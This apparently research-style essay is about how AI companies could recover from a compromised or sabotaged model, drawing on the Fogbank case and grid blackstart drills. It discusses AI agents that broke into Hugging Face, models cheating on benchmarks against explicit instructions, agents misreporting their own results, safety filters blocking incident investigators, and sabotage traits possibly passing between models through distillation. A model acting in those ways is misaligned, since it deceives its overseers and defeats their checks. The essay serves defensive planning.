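Lost skill was only one cause of the delay. The agency had recognised in advance that it lacked the knowledge, staff and factory to make Fogbank. It sensibly planned to build the new factory early, test the process in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. GAO found that the factory opened about a year late, staff did not use the pilot plant as planned, and work on a cheaper substitute came very late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the trouble as a shortage of trained people.

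The agency told the Los Angeles Times that it had not lost its crucial skills. It later acknowledged that retirements had made the job harder, but said that the new Fogbank was as good as the original or better. However much the loss of skill was to blame, the case shows that people can know about such a loss for years and still not deal with it in time.

### Knowledge that dies with its practitioners

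In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge. For example, a designer has to judge how far to trust a calculation about an untested design. New designers learn this by working with experienced ones.

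If all nuclear weapons design stopped and the last designers trained no successors, their knowledge would disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would then have been "uninvented" in a limited sense, since anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work instead of just following instructions. They thought even a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of this loss, because designers would no longer get the experience that trains their judgement.

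The spread of nuclear weapons gives this some support. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from its spies but did not test its own version until 1949. This evidence is imperfect because much of the delay came from producing the plutonium, which the Soviets would have had to do however much know-how they had.

Their argument applies in part to AI. Engineers who look after large training runs also make judgements they find hard to explain, though training logbooks preserve some of the reasoning. People could stop gaining this experience even if AI development continued, because agents would be doing the work. A company might train more models than ever while the number of people who had personally rescued a failing run fell each year.

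AI knowledge is much harder to lose completely than knowledge of bomb design, which governments kept secret and confined to a few laboratories. Universities teach the basics of training a model, and open projects publish their mistakes. The tacit knowledge most at risk is about the largest training runs, because few people have ever managed one and companies keep the details secret for commercial reasons.

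### What software preserves that a factory does not

The loss in both cases is arguably reversible. The United States made Fogbank again, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that a country could reinvent nuclear weapons with considerable effort. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only needed to give Fogbank some priority. The point about priority is fair, but the paper understates how hard the eight years of work were.

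Software should also be easier to recover than a chemical process, because an exact copy of a program contains everything the computer ran, including details whose importance nobody noticed. The written recipe for Fogbank described what its makers thought they were doing, so it left out an impurity that turned out to be essential.

AI systems are also easier to test than warheads, so people can relearn the basics of training a model much faster than the basics of warhead design. A programmer can run a doubtful program hundreds of times a day, while weapons designers under a test ban can't check a design by exploding it. Small training runs cost so little that a newcomer can spoil several in a week and learn from each one.

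These advantages are greatest when people run the saved software unchanged on the system it was made for, and they shrink as soon as someone has to alter it. Anthropic's engineers still had all their code when they removed the workaround that had been hiding the compiler bug, but they couldn't tell from the code that the workaround was essential. Engineers who rewrite old training code for new chips could easily make the same mistake.

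Good records reduce this risk. Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, reports and welding procedures from Rocky Flats, a factory in Colorado that made plutonium cores for American warheads until 1989. The factory evidently documented its work far better than the makers of Fogbank did. An AI company could keep even fuller records, since its agents' actions and conversations are already digital. But somebody still has to find the relevant page among millions and know enough to recognise it.

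### When recovery can't take years

Losing the skills to repair or rebuild a system does far more damage when people can't wait long for it. The United States could wait a year for its refurbished warheads because the old ones were still in service. A company that has switched off a compromised model, or a hospital system that depends on that model, may be able to wait only weeks.

Suppose a job takes a practised team W weeks. An out-of-practice team starts at a fraction s of the practised team's speed and improves steadily until it has fully relearned the job after 24 weeks. During that time, the work it has completed after t weeks, measured in weeks of a practised team's work, is

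s × t + (1 − s) × t² ÷ 48

The team finishes a short job when this equals W. On a job that lasts well beyond the 24 weeks, it just falls 12 × (1 − s) weeks behind. With invented values for s, the result is:

| Starting speed | Job that takes a practised team 4 weeks | Job that takes a practised team 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.1 weeks | 107 weeks |
| 50% | 7.0 weeks | 110 weeks |
| 25% | 9.9 weeks | 113 weeks |

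A team that starts at a quarter of its former speed takes about two and a half times as long on the short job, but only 9% longer on the long one. Some people say lost skill can be recovered and others say its loss removes the fallback, but they may just have different deadlines in mind. The formula assumes that the team can make some progress from the first day. If nobody can do an essential step at all, the whole job is held up until someone learns it.

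Of the three losses, forgetting is probably the quickest to reverse, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A company can't train newcomers from scratch in a few weeks, so it would have to rely on people who already have the skill. Learning to understand an unfamiliar system takes longer than relearning a skill but less time than training newcomers. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time for a team to re-establish its understanding of an important system after its expert leaves. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it assumes that the team has a working system to study and perhaps AI to help explain it. A team without either might need much longer.

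AI companies have one advantage over the makers of Fogbank, which is that many of the people who trained large models before agents could help are still in mid-career. A company could call on them in an emergency, although some now work for its competitors. They would remember how to debug a training run, but the code has changed almost completely since they left.

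## Using older or independent AI models for the recovery

Even if a company's engineers have lost much of their skill, they may be able to have a sound AI model read the logs, search the code and draft replacements while they direct it and check the results. This is a stronger reply to the fallback argument than pointing to saved files, because it doesn't depend on people keeping their skills.

### What makes a helper trustworthy

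A recovery team should want four things from a helper:

1. It doesn't share the fault, either because its developer finished it before the fault arose or because the fault had no way into it.
2. It runs on machines that nobody suspects. An intruder who controls the machines can change a model's answers even if its weights are sound.
3. It is able enough for the job.
4. People can check its work.

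People can partly make up for doubts about a helper model by checking its work. If the model picks out one faulty change from 4,096, an engineer can undo that change and see whether the fault disappears, so it hardly matters whether the model is honest. But if it reports that a million lines of code contain nothing suspicious, people can't confirm this without reading the code themselves. A team can therefore use a model it doesn't fully trust to look for faults, as long as the model can't change anything. It needs a much more trustworthy model to declare something safe or to write training data.

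### Three candidates

The company could use one of its own older models, a rival's model over the internet, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

| | Own older model | Rival's model | Open-weight model on separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of the fault? | Only if the fault came later | Probably, unless the rival trained it on the suspect model's output | Probably, with the same exception |
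| On sound machines? | Only if the company has some left | Probably, since the rival runs it | Yes, if the company has kept or can rent some |
| Able enough? | Less so the further back the fault goes | Often as able as the model it replaces | Usually some months behind the best |
| Can people check its work? | Yes, and staff already know its habits | Yes, but they may not know which model answered | Yes, and they can rerun exactly the same model |
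| Who can withdraw it? | Only the company | The rival | Nobody, once the company has a copy |

An older model is the easiest to arrange, but it is least useful when the fault is old, which is also when the company most needs help. A rival's model may be the most capable, but to use it, a leading AI company would have to show a competitor its code and logs.

In July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents that had broken into its systems. It reports that it first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

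Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model did in hours what would usually take days, and running it on their own machines kept the stolen passwords in the logs from being sent outside the company. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise because distributing open models is its business. It advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

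Its staff also had to choose an AI model to help them before they knew that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. If they had tried an OpenAI model first, and it had not refused, they might have used a model closely related to the attacking ones to explain the attack. A company should therefore prepare models from at least two developers.

A hosted model can also change without the user noticing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some requests and passed others to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later withdrew its latest models. An advance agreement could give a known company fuller access, but the company would still depend on a competitor's decisions during an emergency.

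### Rerunning published research

Several tests measure skills an AI model would need to help with recovery. CORE-Bench, from Princeton University, gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. When the test came out in 2024, the best agent got 21% of these tasks right.

CORE-Bench's makers declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The news site Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% under automatic grading and 95% after people checked the grades. The same model did much worse in the test makers' usual agent program, so a company that archives a model for use in a future recovery should also archive the agent program that suits it.

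These results also show how much ability a company can lose by going back one generation. Opus 4.1 scored 42% under the same automatic grading, according to the university's *Claude Code* results page. It succeeded on about half as many tasks as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than four months later.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave agents the harder task of reproducing the main result of 100 recent machine learning papers without a prepared software environment. Three of the four models they tested were open-weight and ran on the researchers' own cluster, much as a recovery team might run them.

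| What the agent had | Share of results the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data and the paper, but no code | 15% |

AI helpers evidently need good records too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the original code. Those were different papers, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that skilled people can still reproduce some work that these models can't reproduce reliably.

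The low scores probably understate what a team could get from open-weight models. The best overall performer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models. Failed attempts also used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, and a person could have told the agent to keep trying.

### Rewriting software

After a compromise, a company may have a program that works but whose source code it has lost or doesn't trust. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can rewrite such a program. The agent gets the manual and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to large, widely used software such as the database SQLite, with a median of about 8,600 lines of code.

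At the launch in May 2026, none of nine models fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. But the main score is strict, because a single failed test makes the whole program count as a failure, and the median program has 770 tests. A rewritten program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 only 46% of the time (0.999⁷⁷⁰).

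Newer models may do considerably better, although this has been hard to measure for some of them. When outsiders tested Fable 5, its safeguards handed ProgramBench work to a weaker model 100% of the time. The test also has flaws. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers a revised set of 50 tasks, designed to avoid duplicated tests and ways to cheat the grading. Some of the original programs may also have been in the models' training data.

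Models are much better at repairing existing code than at rebuilding a whole system. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) results, which measure how well models fix real bugs in public projects, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%. So for a bug that staff can describe and test, an open-weight model may be nearly as useful as the best closed one. A recovery team should test any model before relying on it to rebuild a whole system.

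Rewriting a program from its behaviour after a compromise can keep out a secret password like Thompson's. A helper that sees only how the program responds to ordinary inputs never sees the password used, so it won't copy it. It would still copy any harmful behaviour that it saw and mistook for normal.

A well-funded team could also give the helper far more time. The ProgramBench agents had at most six hours per program, and Opus 4.7 used less than $4 of computing on each. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000, and it produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

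The compiler still relied on GCC, the established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. This was a single demonstration and produced no score for later models to beat. It shows that agents can rebuild a complicated and important tool, but the conditions were favourable. C has a detailed public standard and large collections of tests, and when the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini used GCC to find out which files their compiler was getting wrong. A company's internal software may have no equivalent working program to compare a rebuilt version against.

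### Reproducing improvements in training

A team that has to retrain a model also needs to recreate the methods that made training efficient. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested this with a public contest to train GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts with one record-holder's program and has to match the next record. Its score is

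(old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − new record).

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half of the improvement.

At launch, the best agents recovered on average less than 20% of the improvements without help, and up to 46% when given a description of what had changed. They did worse when they had to build on their own earlier work. The best agent recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Retraining a large model involves many dependent stages, so a team should check each one before the AI helper starts the next.

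The models those agents used date from early 2025 and are now badly outdated. Nobody seems to have published a later score on the same 19 tasks, but newer agents have done well in a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later reported 2,726 steps for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the May record of 2,930.

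AI agents can also handle the later stages of training for small models. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents prepared data, trained and tested models, and submitted final versions that beat the starting model on all seven tests. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics from 10% to 65% within four hours.

These contests measure how well agents find improvements more than how well they recreate a lost method. The two agents in the May experiment made about 10,000 runs between them, which nobody could do with a model that takes months to train. The tasks in *RECLAIM* needed at most 96 chip-hours each, about one ten-thousandth of what Ai2 used for the main training of its 32-billion-parameter model.

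In all these tests, the agent also has a known target to match, whether a paper's result, a working program or a record time. In a real recovery, the team might not know how the system should behave and might lack the record of why engineers built it that way.

### Agents that misread their own results

An AI model that does good work can still report it inaccurately. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of eight agent runs in a GPT-2 contest, covering 310 experiments with a logged result. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements.

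An agent that makes thousands of attempts can still win the contest this way, because false improvements fail the official timing. A recovery team has to provide that check itself. It should decide in advance what counts as success, keep the test where the helper can't change it, and have someone other than the helper read the result.

The helper also has to follow instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat, judges found that three had cheated on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. A helper that ignores an explicit rule should worry a recovery team, even if the source code it finds might be useful, because the rule might be to stay away from the compromised machines.

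A good model reduces the amount of skilled work, but skilled people still have to design the tests and notice when a convincing result is wrong. With five such people and a good model, a company might manage a recovery that would otherwise take fifty. With none, it would be trusting another model it couldn't check.

### Whether another company's model is really independent

Models from different companies may share faults if one has learned from the other's output. The most surprising evidence is an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

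1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They remove every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. It now names cats more often, though its training data never mentioned them.

If a tendency to sabotage could spread the same way, a rival's model that had learned from the suspect model might be a poor choice to help with the recovery.

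However, the effect largely disappeared in the original experiments when teacher and student came from different base models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), part of each model's internal representation of a trait is specific to that model, so the representation has less effect on a student built differently.

Nief and colleagues found two more conditions that weakened or removed the effect. It vanished when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and takes less compute. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. In one setting, a student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50% of answers with the training instructions and 13% without them, compared with about 9% before training.

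Using a different base model does not guarantee protection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on a million number sequences from a version of Alibaba's Qwen with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student based on Meta's Llama went from naming them in none of 1,000 answers before training to a few percent afterward. The paper also cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through ordinary text.

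That last result matters most here, because companies that train on another model's output mainly use text. This practice, called distillation, is common. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released versions of Qwen and Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

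If the accusation is right, some of the best-known open-weight models learned partly from Claude, so they may be less independent than they look if the fault is in Claude. They could pick up a fault even without subliminal learning, because a student model can learn an unsafe coding habit by copying examples of it. But nobody has shown that a model's hidden plan to sabotage its developers passes to another company's model, and a preference for cats is much simpler to pass on than such a plan.

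Even a small chance of a shared fault makes a second helper much less valuable as a check. Let m be the chance that one helper misses a piece of sabotage, and c the chance that both have the same blind spot and so miss it together. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that both miss it is

c + (1 − c) × m²

If each of two helper models independently misses the sabotage 20% of the time (m), and they share no blind spots, both miss it 4% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance (c) that the sabotage falls in a blind spot they share, both miss it 13.6% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why asking a third and a fourth model may add little. If every model shares the blind spot, the chance that they all miss the sabotage can't fall below c, however many the team asks.

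Choosing a recovery model by its date gives better protection than choosing it by the company that made it, because a model finished before the suspect one first ran can't have learned from it. The team could therefore keep an open-weight model from before that date along with a newer, more capable one. It could use the older model where trust matters most, without updating it on recent data. If the older model shares a base with the suspect one, the risk of hidden transfer is especially high.

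### Which failures a helper covers

Outside help works best when the fault is confined to one company's recent models. Other companies' models are then still available, and some will be nearly as capable as the one that was lost. The team can use them to search code, reconstruct events and write replacements, with people checking the important steps. The July incident was roughly like this, since the models responsible came from one company and Hugging Face could use another's.

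Using an independent model works much less well when the fault is shared across suppliers. The cause could be a corrupted public data set or a flaw in software that many developers use to run their models. The recovery team would then have to find a model from before the fault and accept that it is less capable. If nobody knew when the fault began, the team might have no model it could trust to judge whether a system was sound.

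If the company loses its data centres, or every cloud provider it uses has the same problem, it can't run a model that needs a large cluster, however trustworthy that model is. It could still run a smaller one. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models tested in *RECLAIM*, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 GB at two bytes each and fit in the 80 GB memory of a single Nvidia H100 chip. With one clean server, engineers could still get help reading manuals, searching code and writing repair scripts, but they would need the rest of their machines back before they could retrain a large model.

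## Testing and maintaining the ability to recover

A company may have archived weights, complete source code, experienced engineers and an independent model to help them, and still fail to recover because nobody can find one password. The only reliable way to discover such gaps is to rehearse the recovery. No leading AI company has published the results of a full rehearsal. North American electricity companies must rehearse by law, and the rules they follow are a useful starting point.

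### How power companies prepare for a blackout

An AI company whose engineers need AI to repair its AI has much the same problem as grid operators after a total blackout. Most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and that electricity normally comes from the grid. Operators therefore begin with blackstart units, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission describes as able to generate power without the grid's support. They use each unit to power a line to the next station, and then connect the restored areas to one another.

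The rules are in NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. FERC has approved it, so it is legally enforceable in the United States, and British Columbia has adopted it too. The company that runs a part of the grid must:

- review its restoration plan every year, and confirm at least every five years that the plan would work;
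- keep the plan in both its main and its backup control room;
- ensure that each blackstart unit passes through a test at least once every three calendar years, which includes starting with no support from the grid;
- train its control-room operators in restoration every year;
- take part in drills when the regional coordinator asks.

The owner of a blackstart unit must record how long the unit took to start and any test requirement it did not meet. The owner must also report, within 24 hours, any change to the unit that affects its part in the plan.

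These rules are lenient in some ways. A simulation can satisfy the five-year check, so nobody has to black out a real region. Field staff with special restoration tasks need only two hours of training every two years, and the standard sets no maximum time for restoring power. But the isolated start is a very good test, because a unit that has only started with the grid running may not be able to start without it. Similarly, engineers who have only restored a model with an agent's help may not be able to do it alone.

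An AI company would have to test much more often than every three years, because its models and software change every few months.

### A recovery drill in seven steps

An AI company could run a drill like this:

1. Choose a failure. The organiser writes a scenario and tells the team only what staff would know at the start of a real incident. For example, the newest model has been writing flawed training data, but nobody knows since when.
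2. Withdraw the suspect models. This includes chat assistants, coding agents, automatic code reviewers and any search tool that runs on the same models.
3. Set a time limit. It should depend on how long the company and its customers could manage without the system, even if staff expect to need longer.
4. Restore or rebuild on separate machines. The team may use only the archives, manuals and passwords that it would have in a real emergency.
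5. Train a small model from archived data and code.
6. Grade the result. Someone outside the team does this, using tests chosen in advance that the team has not seen.
7. Record what people could not do. The record should list each missing file, each step that only one person knew how to do, and each point where someone wanted AI help. Every problem then needs a person responsible for it and a deadline.

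The company should run some drills without AI and others with an older or independent model. If the team succeeds only with the model's help, the company must keep that model available. If the team fails even with that help, it probably lacks a record, a machine or a skill that the model can't supply.

Who takes part also affects the result. If the team always includes the company's best infrastructure engineer, managers will learn very little about how a recovery would go when that engineer is away. Picking some of the team at random would make the test fairer.

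Training a small model tests whether the data, code and settings still work together, but it is much weaker evidence that staff could judge what to do when a very large run becomes unstable. To test that judgement cheaply, the organiser could give engineers the log of an old run up to the point where it began to fail, ask what they would do next, and compare their answers with what worked.

A careless drill can cause an accident, as Knight Capital's weekend recovery test did. Drill machines therefore need to be separate from the live service, and someone has to clear out the test data afterwards.

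### A one-page scorecard

The scorecard below covers the four recovery tasks. Its last column lists things that companies might easily mistake for a pass.

| Task | What the team does | Evidence that counts as a pass | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Stops every copy of the suspect model and restores one that is at least a year older | A separate search finds no suspect copy still running. The older model matches its saved test scores, allowing for chance. | The weights are in the archive |
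| Rebuild | Wipes a set of machines and builds the system, training and serving software from source code | The programs match independent builds bit for bit, or staff can explain every difference. No old password works. | A backup loads correctly |
| Retrain | Trains a small model from archived data and code | Test scores fall within the range that old records predict. The lineage shows no data from the suspect model. | The team has a written recipe |
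| Repair | Finds and corrects a fault that the organiser planted | The team identifies the cause, the fault is absent from tests the team hasn't seen, and older tests show no new damage | The symptom stops |

For each task, the company should record one result without AI help and one with it, along with the date, the time taken and the number of people who could have led the work. The company can start the rebuild from an existing bootstrappable build.

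*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an agent may keep a change it has made to itself. Each mandatory check should have a defined subject, pass criterion, version, owner and response to failure. Nobody has tried the full proposal on a real agent, but these requirements are also sensible for a scorecard.

Lonkar also warns that a series of small changes can hide a large decline if people compare each version only with the one before. The same could happen with drills. If a company lets each drill take 10% longer than the last, the fifth repeat can take 61% longer than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without anyone recording a failure. The time limit should stay fixed unless somebody gives a good reason to change it.

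A passed test should also count only for a limited time. A reasonable schedule might be a rollback test with each major model release, a repair exercise every quarter, and a rebuild with a small training run every six months. A company should repeat the relevant test sooner if it changes its chips, replaces its serving software or loses a key engineer.

Even a perfect scorecard covers only what happens inside the company. Lonkar points out that a rollback can't reverse what an agent has already done outside the company.

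### Comprehension audits

A full drill takes too long to cover every part of the stack. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are a quicker way to find out whether anybody understands a particular part, which code-review figures can't show.

The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend long enough there to learn its systems. They choose a "contribution", such as a new data set, a completed experiment or a change to the training method. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

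The auditors study the contribution before telling the people responsible for it. They then call a meeting at short notice and ask how the contribution works, why people designed it that way and how it could fail. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must be able to answer questions.

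Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that fully.

| Grade | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could answer adequately on every important aspect | Nothing compulsory, though auditors may recommend improvements |
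| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area, or a key person has recently left | A manager must correct the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check again |
| Failure | There is a critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in something important | The company pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until it corrects the problem |

If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline or bad performance review for failing.

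### Objections to the audits

Some people might cram before the meeting or recite answers that AI wrote for them. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and a lack of personal penalties to discourage this. These measures should catch a badly prepared contributor, though probably not a very quick learner.

Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues want independent oversight of auditors, and say that a law preventing companies from choosing their own auditor would be stronger. That seems right, but few organisations have the expertise to do the audits, and there are only a handful of leading companies for them to work for.

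Competition could make companies weaken the audits over time. But companies also have reasons to fear losing their understanding, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand. The concern about competition is hard to answer without a law, because the audits are most disruptive when a company is in a hurry.

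People need to understand the work even if AI can review it. Bodkin and colleagues say this is because nobody has yet proved AI review to be adequate. The need to recover is an even better reason, because the AI reviewer may be one of the systems that the company has to switch off.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. If auditors pick contributions at random and the results are independent, each audit has a chance of 1 − f of finding no failure, and n audits have a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ. For a chance p of catching at least one failure, the auditors therefore need

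n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

audits, rounded up. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of catching one, then

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01,

which rounds up to 17. Sixteen audits fall just short, at 98.998%, while 17 give 99.25%. This agrees with the figure that Bodkin and colleagues give.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of catching one | Audits for a 99% chance |
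|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

A few random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they would probably miss one badly understood component among hundreds. To find it, auditors have to target the components where problems are likely or would do the most harm. A recovery team would want them to start with backups, access controls, monitoring and the code that restarts training.

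The formula also shows why one successful drill proves little. A team that fails one drill in ten on average would need to run 29 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A company can't run 29 full rebuilds a year, but it can restore a randomly chosen archived model every week or two.

### Explaining a system and rebuilding it

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet reported a trial of comprehension audits. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, in which two auditors grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. If the audits showed no gaps, it would be unclear whether staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps.

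Even if the audits work, an engineer who can explain a training program may not be able to write it again, get it running on different chips or do either within a week. The audits also concentrate on recent work, so they might never cover a component that nobody has changed for two years, although a rebuild could depend on it.

A drill also treats cramming differently from an audit. An audit should penalise engineers who learned how a system works only after approving it, because they couldn't have judged it properly at the time. In a recovery, engineers need to learn quickly. If they can master an unfamiliar component in two days without AI, the company is in a fairly good position to recover, even if they would have failed the audit. A company therefore needs both tests, and could use audit results to choose components for the next drill.

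### What AI rules and promises require

No AI law or voluntary agreement appears to require anything like the grid's isolated start, though several require plans, reports or audits that could include one.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. They could include recovery drills in that work, but the code does not appear to require a timed rebuild or a practice training run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the EU's approach with bills in US states, notes that governments still disagree about key definitions and what the rules should cover.

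California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require leading developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. Since the laws don't require a company to disclose such a failure, they probably don't require it to practise recovering from one either.

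In their frameworks, the companies mostly set out when they will pause or add safeguards. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the triggers so far have been technical, such as a model's dangerous abilities or signs of misalignment. They know of no published scheme that makes further development depend on whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but these show that management processes exist, not what staff know. Anyone judging a company's ability to recover should therefore ask for its drill records, including the failures.

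The White House accord may offer the best opportunity to test recovery. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews. The standards could require each company to restore an old model in front of its auditors, which would take little time and be hard to fake. The accord would still be voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding.

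The most relevant of IFP's 23 proposals for the US government would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write guidelines for very rapid progress in AI. These would cover how much human oversight automated research needs and when a company should shift its resources elsewhere. IFP thinks most of the value would come from government and industry planning together for the "day after" an explosion in AI abilities. This planning resembles a drill, but it prepares people for AI that improves too fast. A company also needs to prepare for AI that it has to discard.

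### What a fallback costs

People and machines cost more than keeping the files, which costs very little. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Suppose a drill takes ten engineers two weeks, at $10,000 a week each. Training a model with 7 billion parameters costs about $146,000 under the earlier assumptions, and 64 more chips for two weeks cost about $54,000. The total is

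$200,000 + $146,000 + $54,000 = $400,000,

or $800,000 a year for two drills. That is less than a thousandth of the $870 million cost of a very large training run. Comprehension audits would add some staff time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their three-month pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access.

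Spare machines are the expensive part. If a company with 100,000 chips kept 1% of them permanently separate, at $2.50 an hour each, they would cost

1,000 × 8,760 × $2.50 = $21.9 million a year.

It could save most of this cost by using the chips for ordinary work that it can interrupt, but it would then have to clean them before a recovery. Renting chips in an emergency would be cheaper still, if any were available.

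Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the chance of recovery. In the earlier formula, raising that chance by an amount d reduces the expected yearly loss by p × d × (B − A), where p is the yearly chance of a serious failure and B − A is the extra harm if recovery fails. If p is 2% and two drills a year raise the chance of recovery by ten percentage points, they pay for themselves when B − A is more than

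$800,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = $400 million.

A failed recovery could easily cost a leading company that much, since retraining a very large model would cost more than twice as much. With the same improvement, the separate chips would pay for themselves only if B − A were more than about $11 billion. The probabilities are invented, but drills look well worth their cost across a wide range of values. The case for keeping separate chips idle depends much more on whether a failure would harm people outside the company.

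The engineers' time may be harder to get than the money. A manager trying to release a model before a competitor won't want to lose ten good engineers for two weeks. Some recent evidence suggests that slowing down frees people for this kind of work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but many might have remained if the company had kept to its original schedule.

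### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

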